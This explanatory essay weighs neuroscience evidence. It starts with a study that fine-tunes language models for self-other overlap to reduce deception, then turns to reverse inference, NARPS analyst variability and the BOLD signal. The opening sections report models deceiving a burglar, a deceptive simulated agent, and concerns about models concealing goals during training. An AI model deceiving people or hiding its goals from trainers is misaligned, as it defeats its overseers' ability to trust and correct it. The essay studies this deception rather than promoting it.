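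Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), at the company AE Studio, tested this idea on language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They call their method self-other overlap fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model). They cite brain-imaging studies of empathy, altruism and psychopathy as a reason to think that more overlap goes with less deception. Whether the method works on models is a separate question from whether the brain studies gave any reason to expect it to work.

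### Training a model to treat Bob like itself

The training data are pairs of unfinished sentences. In a typical pair, the first sentence tells the model that it has the goal of stealing some item and breaks off where the model would suggest a room to itself. The second makes Bob the thief and breaks off where the model would suggest a room to Bob. As the model processes each sentence, the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, at one chosen layer. They then adjust a small set of added weights to reduce the difference between the two records:

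loss = average of (self activation − other activation)²

No example shows the model an honest answer, and the formula contains no term for honesty. Training three models five times each took about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor.

In the main test's scenario, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds a cheap object and the other an expensive one, which both of them want to steal. Only the model knows which object is in which room. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model has to recommend a room. Carauleanu and colleagues counted recommending the cheap object's room as deception. They ran 250 versions of this test with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training, then changed the wording and the story. The three models, all from 2024 or earlier, had 7, 27 and 78 billion weights.

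| Deceptive answers | Mistral (7 billion) | Gemma (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Main test, with a request to be honest instead of training | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Main test, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Seven reworded tests, before and after | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0.8% |
| "Escape room" story, before and after | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
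| "Treasure hunt" story, before and after | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |

The effects were large, and in the two bigger models they carried over to stories the training sentences did not cover. Scores on a general test of conversation held steady in Mistral and fell by less than half a point out of ten in the others. The models could still tell Bob's point of view from their own. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always said correctly where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time. The size of the effect in Mistral is a little uncertain, because the abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS website gives a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%.

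It is less clear what the models learned. A thief who wants a painting would go to the room that holds it. Training made the model process Bob's case more like its own, and afterwards it sent Bob to that room too, which is the honest answer in this test. A model that had only learned to point to the valuable object would get the same score. Mistral's results suggest something similar. On the seven reworded tests, it chose the cheap object's room 57% of the time before training, which is close to chance, so training seems to have given it a strong preference for one room more than it broke a settled habit of deceiving. A story in which Bob is looking for the cheap object would help distinguish these explanations, because the honest answer would then be the room without the valuable object.

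Gemma's results raise a different doubt. The model's deception fell by 90 percentage points, but the average difference between its self and other activations, measured across one of the two main kinds of layer, did not change. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured the other kind, the attention layers, and found that the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.7. Some fall there was to be expected because they had trained the model on the output of an attention layer, so this result doesn't establish that the model as a whole came to represent itself and Bob more alike.

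They also ran an experiment with two simulated agents, blue and red, moving in a space with a real goal and a fake one. Only blue has information about which goal is real, so red follows blue, and red gets trapped if it reaches the fake goal. The researchers trained a deceptive blue agent by rewarding it when red was near the fake goal, and an honest one without that reward. They then gave the deceptive agent overlap training while keeping its reward for deception, and it came to move much more like the honest agent.

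In this experiment, however, "self" meant that red was out of blue's view and "other" meant that red was in view, so the training pushed blue to react less to red's presence. This kind of overlap makes an agent honest by making it indifferent to others, which is nearly the opposite of empathy. An agent that moves the same way whether or not another is following can't lead its follower into a trap, but it also can't help a follower in trouble.

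### From a brain region to a mental process

In a typical brain-imaging study of empathy, researchers scan volunteers' brains while the volunteers receive a painful stimulus, and again while they watch someone else receive one. If the same region responds both times, concluding that the volunteers shared the other person's pain is a reverse inference.

Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), described an "epidemic" of such reasoning. One of his examples is a study that found activity in the striatum when volunteers punished people who had cheated them, and concluded that the volunteers found this rewarding. The argument is that rewards activate the striatum, the striatum was active, and so there was a reward. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The conclusion would follow only if nothing but rewards activated the striatum.

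An argument that is not deductively valid can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The probability that a process and some activity occur together can be written out from either end, starting with the activity or with the process:

P(process given activity) × P(activity) = P(activity given process) × P(process)

The same equation holds for the absence of the process:

P(no process given activity) × P(activity) = P(activity given no process) × P(no process)

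Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(activity) and leaves the familiar rule for updating odds, in which the scan counts only through the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(activity given process) ÷ P(activity given no process)

Poldrack took his numbers from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He chose Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks link to language, and counted how often comparisons reported activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide.

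| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Activity there would therefore raise a 50% prior probability of language processing to 69%. This is weak evidence by a common convention, which sets the threshold at 3, even though the link between Broca's area and language is one of the best known in neuroscience.

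Even odds are also a generous starting point, since only 27% of the comparisons in the database involved language. Of the 365 comparisons that activated the region, 166 (45%) involved language. Poldrack adds that researchers mostly use reverse inference when their task did not directly manipulate the process of interest, and that the starting probability should be low in those cases.

The ratio also depends on the size of the region. It rose to 4.5 with a cube 4 millimetres wide and fell to 1.7 with one 40 millimetres wide. Broca's area, as anatomists usually draw it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube. The database's coarse labels are another limit. "Language" covers grammar, meaning and the sounds of speech. "Empathy" is at least as broad, since it can mean feeling distress at the sight of suffering, working out what someone else feels, or wanting to help.

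The inference about empathy depends heavily on the anterior insula, a patch of cortex folded into the side of the brain. Carauleanu and colleagues describe it as a region involved in empathy, and the extraordinary altruists in the studies they cite showed increased overlap there. But Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, list studies that also connect it with pain, awareness of the body, noticing errors, sustained attention, the sounds of speech and working memory. Chang and co-authors (2012) refer to the insula's "remarkably high base rate of activation". They found that nearly every kind of task tends to activate its anterior part, and that the strongest associations are with switching between tasks and holding back a response.

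A high base rate limits the likelihood ratio. The ratio's numerator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the rate of activity without the process. According to slides by Poldrack, some points in the insula are active in as many as 20% of all studies. If a point is active in 20% of tasks that involve no empathy, the ratio can be at most 5, and only if every empathy task activates the point. If 30% of empathy tasks activate it, the ratio is 1.5, which would raise a probability of 25% to 33%. If 22% do, the ratio is 1.1, and the scan provides almost no evidence of empathy.

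In 2011 the New York Times ignored this problem when it published an opinion piece, headlined "You Love Your iPhone. Literally.", that took activity in the insula as a sign of love. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to the paper to object.

### Whether the anterior cingulate is selective for pain

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, presents the same difficulty. It responds when a person feels pain, when they see someone else in pain, and during many tasks unrelated to pain. Most researchers had concluded that its activity is weak evidence of what a person is experiencing.

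Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) disagreed in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*. They pointed out that a region can be associated much more strongly with one process than with the others that activate it. They looked for such an association using Neurosynth, a program that collects the locations of activity and the words used in more than 10,000 fMRI papers. At seven of eight points along the dorsal anterior cingulate, activity reliably predicted that a paper used the word "pain". It predicted "conflict" at one point, and "executive" and "salience" at none. They reported a similar result for the anterior insula, although Chang's group had used the same program to link that region with task-switching.

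Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, replied that it couldn't support this conclusion. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015), he noted that Lieberman and Eisenberger had ranked terms by z-score, which measures how confident one can be that an association exists, not how strong it is. Pain has been studied a great deal, so its z-scores are high. When Yarkoni compared the strength of the associations, other terms often ranked above pain. At one location, "experiencing" scored 86%, "pain" 82% and "empathic" 81%. Pain is also easy to produce at full strength in a scanner, whereas photographs meant to frighten or disgust volunteers usually have mild effects. Comparing the two can make a region look specialised for pain when it is responding to intensity. Yarkoni did accept that painful stimulation preferentially activates parts of the region.

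In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies in the database that had reported activity close to one of Lieberman and Eisenberger's points. Only 12% were about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a 2018 review, gives figures from the same count for other topics, including attention (19%), memory (12%) and emotion (12%). Wager and colleagues added that only a small minority of cells in this region respond to pain in single-neuron recordings.

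Most of the gap between 82% and 12% comes from the starting odds. Neurosynth's percentages assume that half of all papers use the term, so a score of 82% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. But only 410 of the 10,903 papers in the database used "pain" often enough to count, which makes the starting odds about 1 to 26. Multiplying those odds by 4.6 gives a probability of about 15%, close to what Wager and colleagues found by reading papers. Activity there is associated with pain and makes it several times more likely, but it isn't selective for pain, which is still an unlikely explanation.

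### Ways to strengthen the inference

*When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023), an fMRI study that itself relies on a reverse inference, calls the view that all such inferences are invalid "overly pessimistic and unwarranted". Poldrack never held that view. He recommended choosing smaller regions, examining networks instead of single areas, and adding behavioural evidence such as reaction times.

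Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, proposed reasoning in the other direction. Suppose two conditions of an experiment involve different mental processes according to one theory, but not according to a rival theory. If the conditions produce patterns of brain activity that differ in kind, and not only in strength, that favours the first theory, whatever else the active regions do. The only assumption is that a single process doesn't use different regions in different conditions of the same experiment.

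Henson's example concerns recognition memory, where psychologists disagree about whether there is one process or two. His group compared words that volunteers distinctly remembered seeing with words that merely felt familiar. A region near the back of the brain was more active for remembered words, and a region in the right frontal lobe was more active for familiar ones, which seemed to support the two-process theory. A second experiment found that the frontal region responded whenever volunteers were unsure, whether they judged a word old or new. Its activity probably reflected double-checking rather than a separate type of memory. Forward inference can therefore go wrong when the true explanation is not among the theories being compared.

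For empathy, this method could show that feeling pain and watching someone else in pain involve different processes. But the overlap theory depends on the two sharing a process, and because fMRI is so coarse, failing to find a difference with it is poor evidence that they do.

A second defence restricts the inference to a particular task. Poldrack and Yarkoni credit it to Hutzler, Klein and Machery, and give the example that a certain pattern might indicate the decoding of written letters if the person is known to be reading. Suppose a region is active in 60% of cases where a process occurs and in 50% of all other cases. The ratio of these rates is 1.2, which is too low to be useful. If, within one task, the first rate is still 60% but the second is only 10%, the ratio is 6. This improvement depends on knowing what else could activate the region during that task. Restricting the inference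 to a task where people watch a needle enter another person's hand doesn't isolate empathy, because they may also be startled, pay close attention or worry about being next.

Whole-brain decoding uses the pattern of activity across thousands of points at once. Researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on scans with known labels and test it on new ones. Poldrack and Yarkoni report that one classifier identified which of eight tasks a person was doing with more than 80% accuracy, after training only on other people. Another chose correctly among 26 task comparisons more than half the time, while guessing would be right about once in 26. These results are much better than a single region allows. However, *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) warns that high accuracy usually comes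 from choosing among a few narrow options, and that there was little evidence that classifiers worked at new sites or with new experimental designs.

In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf makes a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect decoder. Any reliable sign of a mental process is enough to predict that it is under way, but explaining the process requires finding the tissue that carries it out. Doctors diagnose diabetes from a form of haemoglobin in the blood, but that haemoglobin doesn't cause the disease. Similarly, a classifier may tell two tasks apart from activity in the motor cortex because the tasks call for different finger movements. It can even give heavy weight to a location that on its own contains no information about the task, if that improves its overall score.

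Weiskopf also describes a trade-off between accuracy and stability. In a study by Rasmussen and colleagues, the settings that gave the best accuracy, about 72%, produced maps of important locations that did not agree at all from one run to the next. Settings that made the maps moderately consistent reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than chance. Researchers therefore can't rely on the most accurate classifier alone to show where in the brain empathy happens.

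### Shared activity and mirror neurons

The claim that empathy is overlap between self and other goes beyond ordinary reverse inference. It assumes that brain activity is the same during one's own pain and someone else's, that this shared activity makes people empathetic, and that empathy makes them kind or honest.

The first step is already uncertain, because fMRI is so coarse that a scan would show overlap even if one population of neurons responded to a person's own pain and a neighbouring population to other people's. The review *The Role of Cingulate Cortex in Vicarious Pain* reports that researchers disagree about whether the same or separate populations respond in the cingulate cortex, and that studies have found both shared and distinct activity. Wager and colleagues mention a related case involving physical pain and social rejection. Both activate the dorsal anterior cingulate, which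 had encouraged the idea that rejection literally hurts, but a closer analysis of the activity patterns found that the region represents them differently.

Some of the studies that Carauleanu and colleagues cite compare finer patterns of brain activity, across many measurement points. Kathryn Berluti and colleagues (2020), for example, found that responses to one's own pain and to others' pain were less similar in people with psychopathic traits. This is better evidence than an overlap between active brain regions, but Weiskopf's objection still applies, because two patterns can be similar for reasons other than shared pain. If someone is alarmed both by receiving a shock and by watching someone else receive one, the alarm alone will make the patterns similar.

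Mirror neurons seem to avoid the problem of resolution because the same cell responds to self and other. These cells, first recorded in monkeys, fire both when the animal performs an action, such as grasping food, and when it sees another individual perform it. But grasping is an action, not a feeling, and the cells could simply help the monkey recognise or predict what others are doing. Such predictions are as useful to a rival as to a friend. A good liar, for example, works out what his victim will believe by imagining what he would believe in the same position. Carauleanu and colleagues themselves mention AI agents that predict what others will do from what the agents would do in their place.

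The evidence for the later steps is correlational and comes from comparing groups of people. Carauleanu and colleagues cite work in which extraordinary altruists showed more overlap than other people and people with psychopathic traits showed less. They also cite separate work in which altruists lied less when a lie would hurt someone and people with psychopathic traits deceived more. Overlap could be a result of caring about others instead of its cause. People who care more about a stranger's pain probably watch it more attentively, and attention alone could increase the brain's response. None of the cited work involved changing the amount of overlap in anyone's brain to test its effects. Other analysts might also get different answers from the same imaging data, which is a general risk with brain imaging.

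Correlations don't combine in a chain, either. Suppose overlap has a correlation of 0.4 with altruism, and altruism has a correlation of 0.4 with honesty. These are invented figures, but respectable ones for psychology. The correlation between overlap and honesty must then lie within

0.4 × 0.4 ± √((1 − 0.4²) × (1 − 0.4²)) = 0.16 ± 0.84

or anywhere from −0.68 to 1. People with more overlap could be less honest on average, and both of the original findings would still be true.

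### What the scans add to the experiments on models

The altruists' scans would look the same if overlap training had failed on all three language models. They bear on the method only if some general principle connects overlap with honesty in both brains and language models. The scans give limited support to such a principle in people and very little to its extension to a network that has never felt pain, so their likelihood ratio for the claim that the method works is close to 1. The results with Bob are far stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect on behaviour.

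Neuroscience is easier to defend here as a source of ideas. Most methods for making models honest reward good answers, while this one changes a measurable quantity inside the model, and research on empathy suggested which quantity to try. The experiment takes an hour on one processor, so the idea doesn't need much support to be worth testing.

The analogy with the brain would matter more in situations that developers can't test directly. Carauleanu and colleagues hope that weakening the distinction between self and other will make it harder for a model to behave well during training while concealing other goals. They haven't yet tried the method on a model with something to conceal, and they call this an important next step. A capable enough model might pass every test its developers could devise, and the developers would then need to understand why overlap should lead to honesty. The human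 studies don't explain this, since they haven't established whether overlap leads to honesty even in people.

Further experiments on models could better test whether overlap between self and other explains the reduced deception. One option is to repeat the training with sentences about two other people, say Alice and Bob, in place of the model and Bob. If that reduced deception just as much, the overlap would not be the explanation.

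## Seventy analyses of one brain-imaging study of value

Two competent researchers can analyse the same brain scans and reach opposite conclusions. To tell whether a region was active, researchers have to correct the recordings for head movement, fit each brain to a common template, smooth the images, build a statistical model of the task and choose a threshold for significance. Each step has several defensible options. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) measured how much these choices affect the results. Their project, the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), gave 70 teams the same scans of people deciding whether to gamble and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses.

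### Two accounts of how the brain weighs losses

Most people are loss-averse, meaning that losing a sum of money bothers them more than winning the same sum pleases them. A simple model of a coin-toss gamble is

value = ½ × gain − ½ × λ × loss

where λ (lambda) is the extra weight a person gives to losses. If λ is 2, a gamble to win 20 or lose 10 has a value of ½ × 20 − ½ × 2 × 10 = 0, and the person doesn't mind whether she takes it.

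In the mixed-gambles task, people lie in a scanner and accept or reject a series of such gambles. Because the possible gain and the possible loss vary separately, researchers can estimate how the signal at each point in the brain changes with each of them:

BOLD signal = baseline + a × gain + b × loss + noise

Earlier studies supported two accounts of how the brain responds to losses. In the first, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a loosely bounded area low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, respond more to larger gains and less to larger losses, so a is positive and b is negative in the same tissue. Tom, Fox and colleagues reported this pattern in 2007, from 16 people. In the second, losses engage regions associated with negative emotion, such as the amygdala, where b should be positive. De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs provided causal evidence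 for the amygdala's role in 2010, when they found that damage to it eliminated loss aversion about money, though they studied only two patients.

The earlier studies also differed in the amounts of money they offered. Tom's group made the losses half as large as the gains, so that a typical loss-averse person would accept about half of the gambles. Other researchers used the same range for gains and losses. The difference could matter if the brain adjusts its responses to the range of amounts on offer. Halving the range of losses would then double the response to each unit of loss, which would look like loss aversion in the brain even if the person weighed gains and losses equally.

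Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues therefore used both designs. They scanned 108 people, 54 in an "equal indifference" group with the smaller losses and 54 in an "equal range" group with gains and losses on the same scale.

### Nine hypotheses and the teams' answers

The organisers recruited analysts on social media and at a conference. Ninety-seven teams registered and 70 delivered results, with 180 members in 17 countries or regions. All but one of these teams had at least one member who had already published fMRI research. The teams had up to 100 days and could start from the raw scans or from a version the organisers had cleaned up. They promised not to discuss their results. The organisers asked them to work as they would in their own laboratories and to answer yes or no to each hypothesis, using a test that corrected for searching the whole brain. No two teams analysed the data in the same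 way.

| Hypothesis | Group | Teams that answered yes | Supported by the pooled maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with potential gains | Equal indifference | 37.1% | No |
| vmPFC activity rises with potential gains | Equal range | 21.4% | Yes |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with potential gains | Equal indifference | 22.9% | No |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with potential gains | Equal range | 32.9% | Yes |
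| vmPFC activity falls with potential losses | Equal indifference | 84.3% | Yes |
| vmPFC activity falls with potential losses | Equal range | 32.9% | Yes |
| Amygdala activity rises with potential losses | Equal indifference | 5.7% | No |
| Amygdala activity rises with potential losses | Equal range | 5.7% | No |
| Amygdala responds more to losses in the equal range group | Both | 5.7% | No |

The teams largely agreed about the amygdala and about the effect of losses on vmPFC in the equal indifference group. On the other five hypotheses, between 21.4% and 37.1% of teams reported an effect. Two randomly chosen teams would disagree about a given one of these five hypotheses about 41% of the time. Across all nine hypotheses, an average of 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

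The teams did not expect this disagreement. They rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence in each answer and how similar they thought their result was to other teams' results. On the five hypotheses that divided them, the median confidence was 6 or 7, and the median similarity rating was 7 for each.

### Why the teams disagreed

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that the smoothness of a team's statistical map was the analysis feature most strongly associated with a positive answer. Analysts blur their images to average out noise, and a smoother map contains fewer independent points, so weaker effects can count as significant under common correction methods. But the amount of blurring teams chose did not predict their answers. Other steps also affected smoothness. Teams that included head movement in their statistical model, for example, had less smooth maps.

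Results also varied with the software used. The odds of a positive answer were 6.69 times as high for teams that used the FSL package as for teams that used SPM, its main rival. If 20% of SPM analyses found some effect (odds of 1 to 4), this ratio would imply that about 63% of FSL analyses found it.

A third influence was the method of correcting for multiple comparisons. The standard template in this study had 228,483 voxels, or measurement points. Testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 11,400 false positives if there were no real effects, so every team needed a stricter rule. Parametric rules, which assume that the noise has a particular mathematical form, gave more positive answers than nonparametric ones, which estimate the noise by reshuffling the data.

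Together these features explain only a small part of the spread. On a scale where 1 is a complete explanation, smoothness and software each added about 0.04 and the correction method 0.02. Using the organisers' cleaned-up data made no detectable difference.

Some teams appear to have made mistakes. For gains in the equal indifference group, seven teams produced maps with the opposite pattern to those of the main group of teams. Of the six that described their models in enough detail to check, four had failed to separate the effect of the gain's size from that of doing the task at all. Regions that track value tend to become less active during demanding tasks, so mixing the two effects can reverse the map. The other two had included several variables that overlapped with the gain, which changed the meaning of the estimate they reported.

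Different ideas of where vmPFC is and what counts as significant do not seem to explain why the teams disagreed. When the organisers applied the same definition of each brain region and a single threshold to every team's map, the answers remained about as divided as before. They used standard definitions for the striatum and amygdala, but no standard anatomical atlas defines vmPFC, so they pieced together a definition from several atlas regions and a map of earlier studies that used the term.

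The teams' results still varied because their maps differed in height as well as shape, and correlation measures only shape. Suppose one team's map peaks at a z-score of 4 in vmPFC, and another team's map has the same shape but is only 60% as high throughout. The two maps correlate perfectly, but with a threshold of 3.1 the first team reports an effect and the second, whose peak is 2.4, reports none. The actual differences in height were large. When new people are scanned, such scores normally vary with a standard deviation of at least 1. Among teams analysing the same people, the typical standard deviation was between 1.13 and 1.85, depending on the hypothesis, and at some points in the brain it exceeded 5.

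### What the teams had in common

The maps that teams produced before applying any threshold were more alike than their answers. For each hypothesis, a large cluster of teams had similar maps, with average correlations of 0.44 to 0.85 within the cluster, compared with 0.18 to 0.52 across all pairs of teams. In the largest cluster for gains in the equal indifference group, 38% of teams said that vmPFC responded and the rest said it did not, despite having similar maps.

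An average of all the usable maps, adjusted because they came from the same scans, showed significant activity for every hypothesis but one of the nine, the comparison of amygdala activity between groups. This is good evidence that the scans contained real signals that many individual analyses missed.

However, "significant activity" here means activity somewhere in the brain. As the table shows, the pooled map supported only four hypotheses in the region they named. These include three that at least two-thirds of teams had rejected. The two unsupported hypotheses outside the amygdala both concern gains in the equal indifference group, where the seven upside-down maps probably lowered the average. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, a 2025 paper on how to pool such results, stresses that the approach assumes every analysis is correct. Its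 methods therefore can't detect a faulty model, and pooling doesn't increase the number of people in the sample.

On the dispute about losses, the results favour the account in which vmPFC becomes less active as the possible loss grows. They are weaker evidence against an amygdala response to losses, because the amygdala is small and a test strict enough for the whole brain can easily miss a modest response there. The scans also don't contradict the findings from the two patients, since a region can be necessary for loss aversion without its average activity rising with the size of each loss.

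### Bets on the outcome

Before revealing the results, the organisers opened two prediction markets, one for team members and one for other researchers. Each trader received tokens worth $50 and bet on the share of teams that would confirm each hypothesis. On average across the hypotheses, the 65 outside researchers who traded predicted 69.0% and the 83 team members predicted 59.9%. The actual average was 27.6%. The outside researchers' lowest prediction for any hypothesis was 47.6%.

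Team members ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96 between their prices and the results. They tended to bet in line with what their own team had found, which may explain their advantage. The comparison between the two groups is rough because each market covered only nine hypotheses. The trading page also described two of the amygdala hypotheses incorrectly for the first four days, but the overestimates in both markets extended well beyond the amygdala hypotheses. Most of the traders worked in the field, so someone outside it who reads a single imaging paper is unlikely to be better calibrated.

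### New people instead of new analysts

NARPS measured how much analysts disagreed about the same data, not whether the findings replicated in new data. Even if all seventy teams had agreed on the results for the 108 participants, those results might not have held for other people.

Large replication projects in psychology show that many published results can fail to replicate in new samples. *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results* describes one project that repeated 100 published experiments. A positive result was reported in 97% of the original experiments and 36% of the replications. These were mostly experiments on behaviour, so the figures don't transfer directly to brain imaging, where repeating a study costs far more.

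Small samples are one reason to expect trouble in imaging as well. The power of a study is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* (2025) repeats a common criticism of the field, that low power leads researchers to miss true effects and also fills the literature with false ones. The second consequence is less obvious, but it follows from the likelihood ratio:

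likelihood ratio of a significant result = power ÷ false-positive rate

With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the ratio is 16, and a positive result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 20% to 80%. With 20% power, the ratio is 4, and a positive result raises that probability only to 50%.

The false-positive rate may also be higher than researchers intend. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested this in *Cluster failure* (2016) by analysing scans of resting people as if they had been doing a task, so any effect they found had to be false. A popular test for clusters of active voxels was supposed to give false positives 5% of the time, but in the worst settings it gave them up to 70% of the time. At that rate a positive result has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.4, however many people are in the study. Other settings and methods did much better, so the problem affects some published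 results far more than others.

Reliability across repeated scans is a separate issue. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) pooled 90 experiments in which people did the same task in a scanner more than once. The average reliability was about 0.4, where 1 means that differences between people stay exactly the same from one scan to the next. An effect that is robust on average can still score low. For example, if nearly everyone's vmPFC responds to money to about the same degree, there is little stable difference between people to measure.

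Low reliability weakens claims about individuals, because it shrinks the correlations that researchers can observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If a brain response has a true correlation of 0.5 with loss aversion, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the scan and 0.8 for the behavioural measure, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.28. They would need about 96 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 29 if both measures were perfectly reliable. *Subjective value and decision entropy are jointly encoded by aligned gradients* (2020) reports that individual differences in loss aversion matched differences in brain response. It used the same 108 people as NARPS, so it is a further analysis of the data, not a replication. Unreliable measures also make effects harder to detect in empathy research that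 compares altruists and people with psychopathic traits.

The evidence for an average response to value is much stronger. Bartra, McGuire and Kable combined 206 fMRI studies in 2013 and found that activity in vmPFC and the ventral striatum consistently rose with value. The studies used many kinds of reward and came from many laboratories, so no single sample or choice of software can account for the pattern. However, publication bias affects meta-analyses, and any error shared by most of the studies would also affect the combined result.

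*Decomposition of Reinforcement Learning Deficits in Disordered Gambling via Drift Diffusion Modeling* (2024) tested some of these signals in new people. It took its search region from two meta-analyses of value, so the choice of region did not depend on the study's own results. As people learned which options paid off, activity in vmPFC followed the average value of the options, and activity in the ventral striatum followed the reward prediction error. A third signal from earlier work, the difference in value between the chosen and rejected options, did not appear. Finding two of the three signals is encouraging, but the missing one is the most directly related to choice.

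Researchers could soon have a better idea of whether samples or analysts cause more of the variation. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) released results from 24 typical analyses of the same 1,080 people, together with results for 1,000 groups of 50. Researchers can use these to compare different people under the same analysis, or different analyses of the same people. However, the tasks involved simple movements, which probably produce clearer signals than weighing up a gamble.

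### Whether the signal follows neural activity

All of this takes for granted that a higher BOLD signal means more neural activity. That holds only if the extra blood flow to active neurons outpaces their extra use of oxygen:

oxygen use = blood flow × share of oxygen extracted × oxygen content of arterial blood

If blood flow rises by 6.5% and oxygen use by only 3.1%, the tissue extracts about 3% less of the oxygen passing through it. The blood that leaves is richer in oxygen, so the BOLD signal rises. If flow increased too little relative to oxygen use, the signal would fall. In a standard model, a 23% rise in oxygen use with only a 5% rise in flow lowers the BOLD signal by 1.3%, even though the neurons are more active.

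In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They scanned 40 people doing mental arithmetic, recalling events from their own lives, doing an easy control task or resting. They measured the BOLD signal and used other MRI measurements to estimate blood flow and oxygen extraction, from which they calculated oxygen use. In the arithmetic task, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the BOLD signal in 31% of the voxels whose signal rose and 66% of those whose signal fell. Overall, about 40% of responsive voxels were "discordant" in this sense.

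In the same voxels, signal and oxygen use could change in the same direction during one task and in opposite directions during another. Where the signal rose during recall and fell during arithmetic, estimated oxygen use rose in both tasks, by 3.5% and 1.7% respectively. Scans of ten more people, with matching image resolutions, again gave a figure of 40%.

A 2026 reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, disputes the conclusion. Epp and colleagues had classified each voxel by the average change in oxygen use across people, without testing whether that average differed reliably from zero. If one person's estimate is −50% and another's is +40%, the sign of the average means little. The reanalysis cites a simulation by Huth in which BOLD and oxygen use always changed together, yet moderate measurement noise alone made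 them appear to change in opposite directions in about 40% of voxels.

When the reanalysis required a statistically significant change in oxygen use, 77.2% of the responsive voxels could not be classified at all. The rest showed a sharp contrast:

| | Oxygen use agreed with BOLD | Oxygen use opposed BOLD | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD signal rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| BOLD signal fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

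On these figures, a rise in the signal is fairly trustworthy where the change in oxygen use is clear enough to check. A fall is unreliable, because oxygen use rose in about nine out of ten of the clear cases where the signal fell.

eLife published the reanalysis with its reviews. Its editors called the case convincing, but the reviewers had reservations. One pointed out that a non-significant change is not proof of no change, so the unclassified voxels may include many where oxygen use stayed flat while the signal rose. Another noted that the reanalysis selected its voxels and calculated changes in oxygen use differently from the original, which might account for some of the 77.2%. The same reviewer also suggested that the original measurements could have produced false discordance by overestimating blood volume and underestimating flow in tissue with a lot of arterial blood.

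Epp and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. In some of their checks, they kept only voxels with significant changes in flow or oxygen use, and still found discordance in 11 to 29% of voxels with a rising signal and 68 to 78% of those with a falling one. The two sides therefore agree that falling signals are hard to interpret, and differ mainly over rising ones. It is unclear whether Epp's group has responded to the reanalysis. Other researchers have joined the debate, including Chen and colleagues in Nature Neuroscience.

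Studies that record neurons directly also provide mixed evidence on how closely blood flow tracks neural activity. Laurent, Jacques and colleagues reported in 2025 that the BOLD signal closely matched the rises and falls in single-neuron responses in human association cortex, evidence that estimates of oxygen use can't provide. But *A New View on Neurovascular Coupling* (Andrews, 2026) describes experiments in mice in which touch and pain produced different responses in the blood vessels of the cortex despite similar overall neural activity. If the same is true of people, a difference between scans of pain and of some milder experience could partly reflect how blood vessels respond rather than how neurons do. The Transmitter's *Arousal neurons' activity explains brain's blood flow dynamics in mice* raises a further problem for studies of value. A gamble with more at stake is also more arousing,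 so arousal could account for some of the difference in blood flow between gambles.

The most widely reported result in NARPS is that vmPFC activity falls as potential losses grow. How this dispute affects that result depends on whether the signal dropped below its baseline. If it stayed above baseline and rose less when potential losses were larger, the reassuring figures for rising signals apply. If it dropped below baseline, nobody can be confident that the neurons became less active. Parts of vmPFC belong to the default mode network, a set of regions whose signal often falls during demanding tasks and where Epp and colleagues found discordance to be common.

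### What an argument about human values can use

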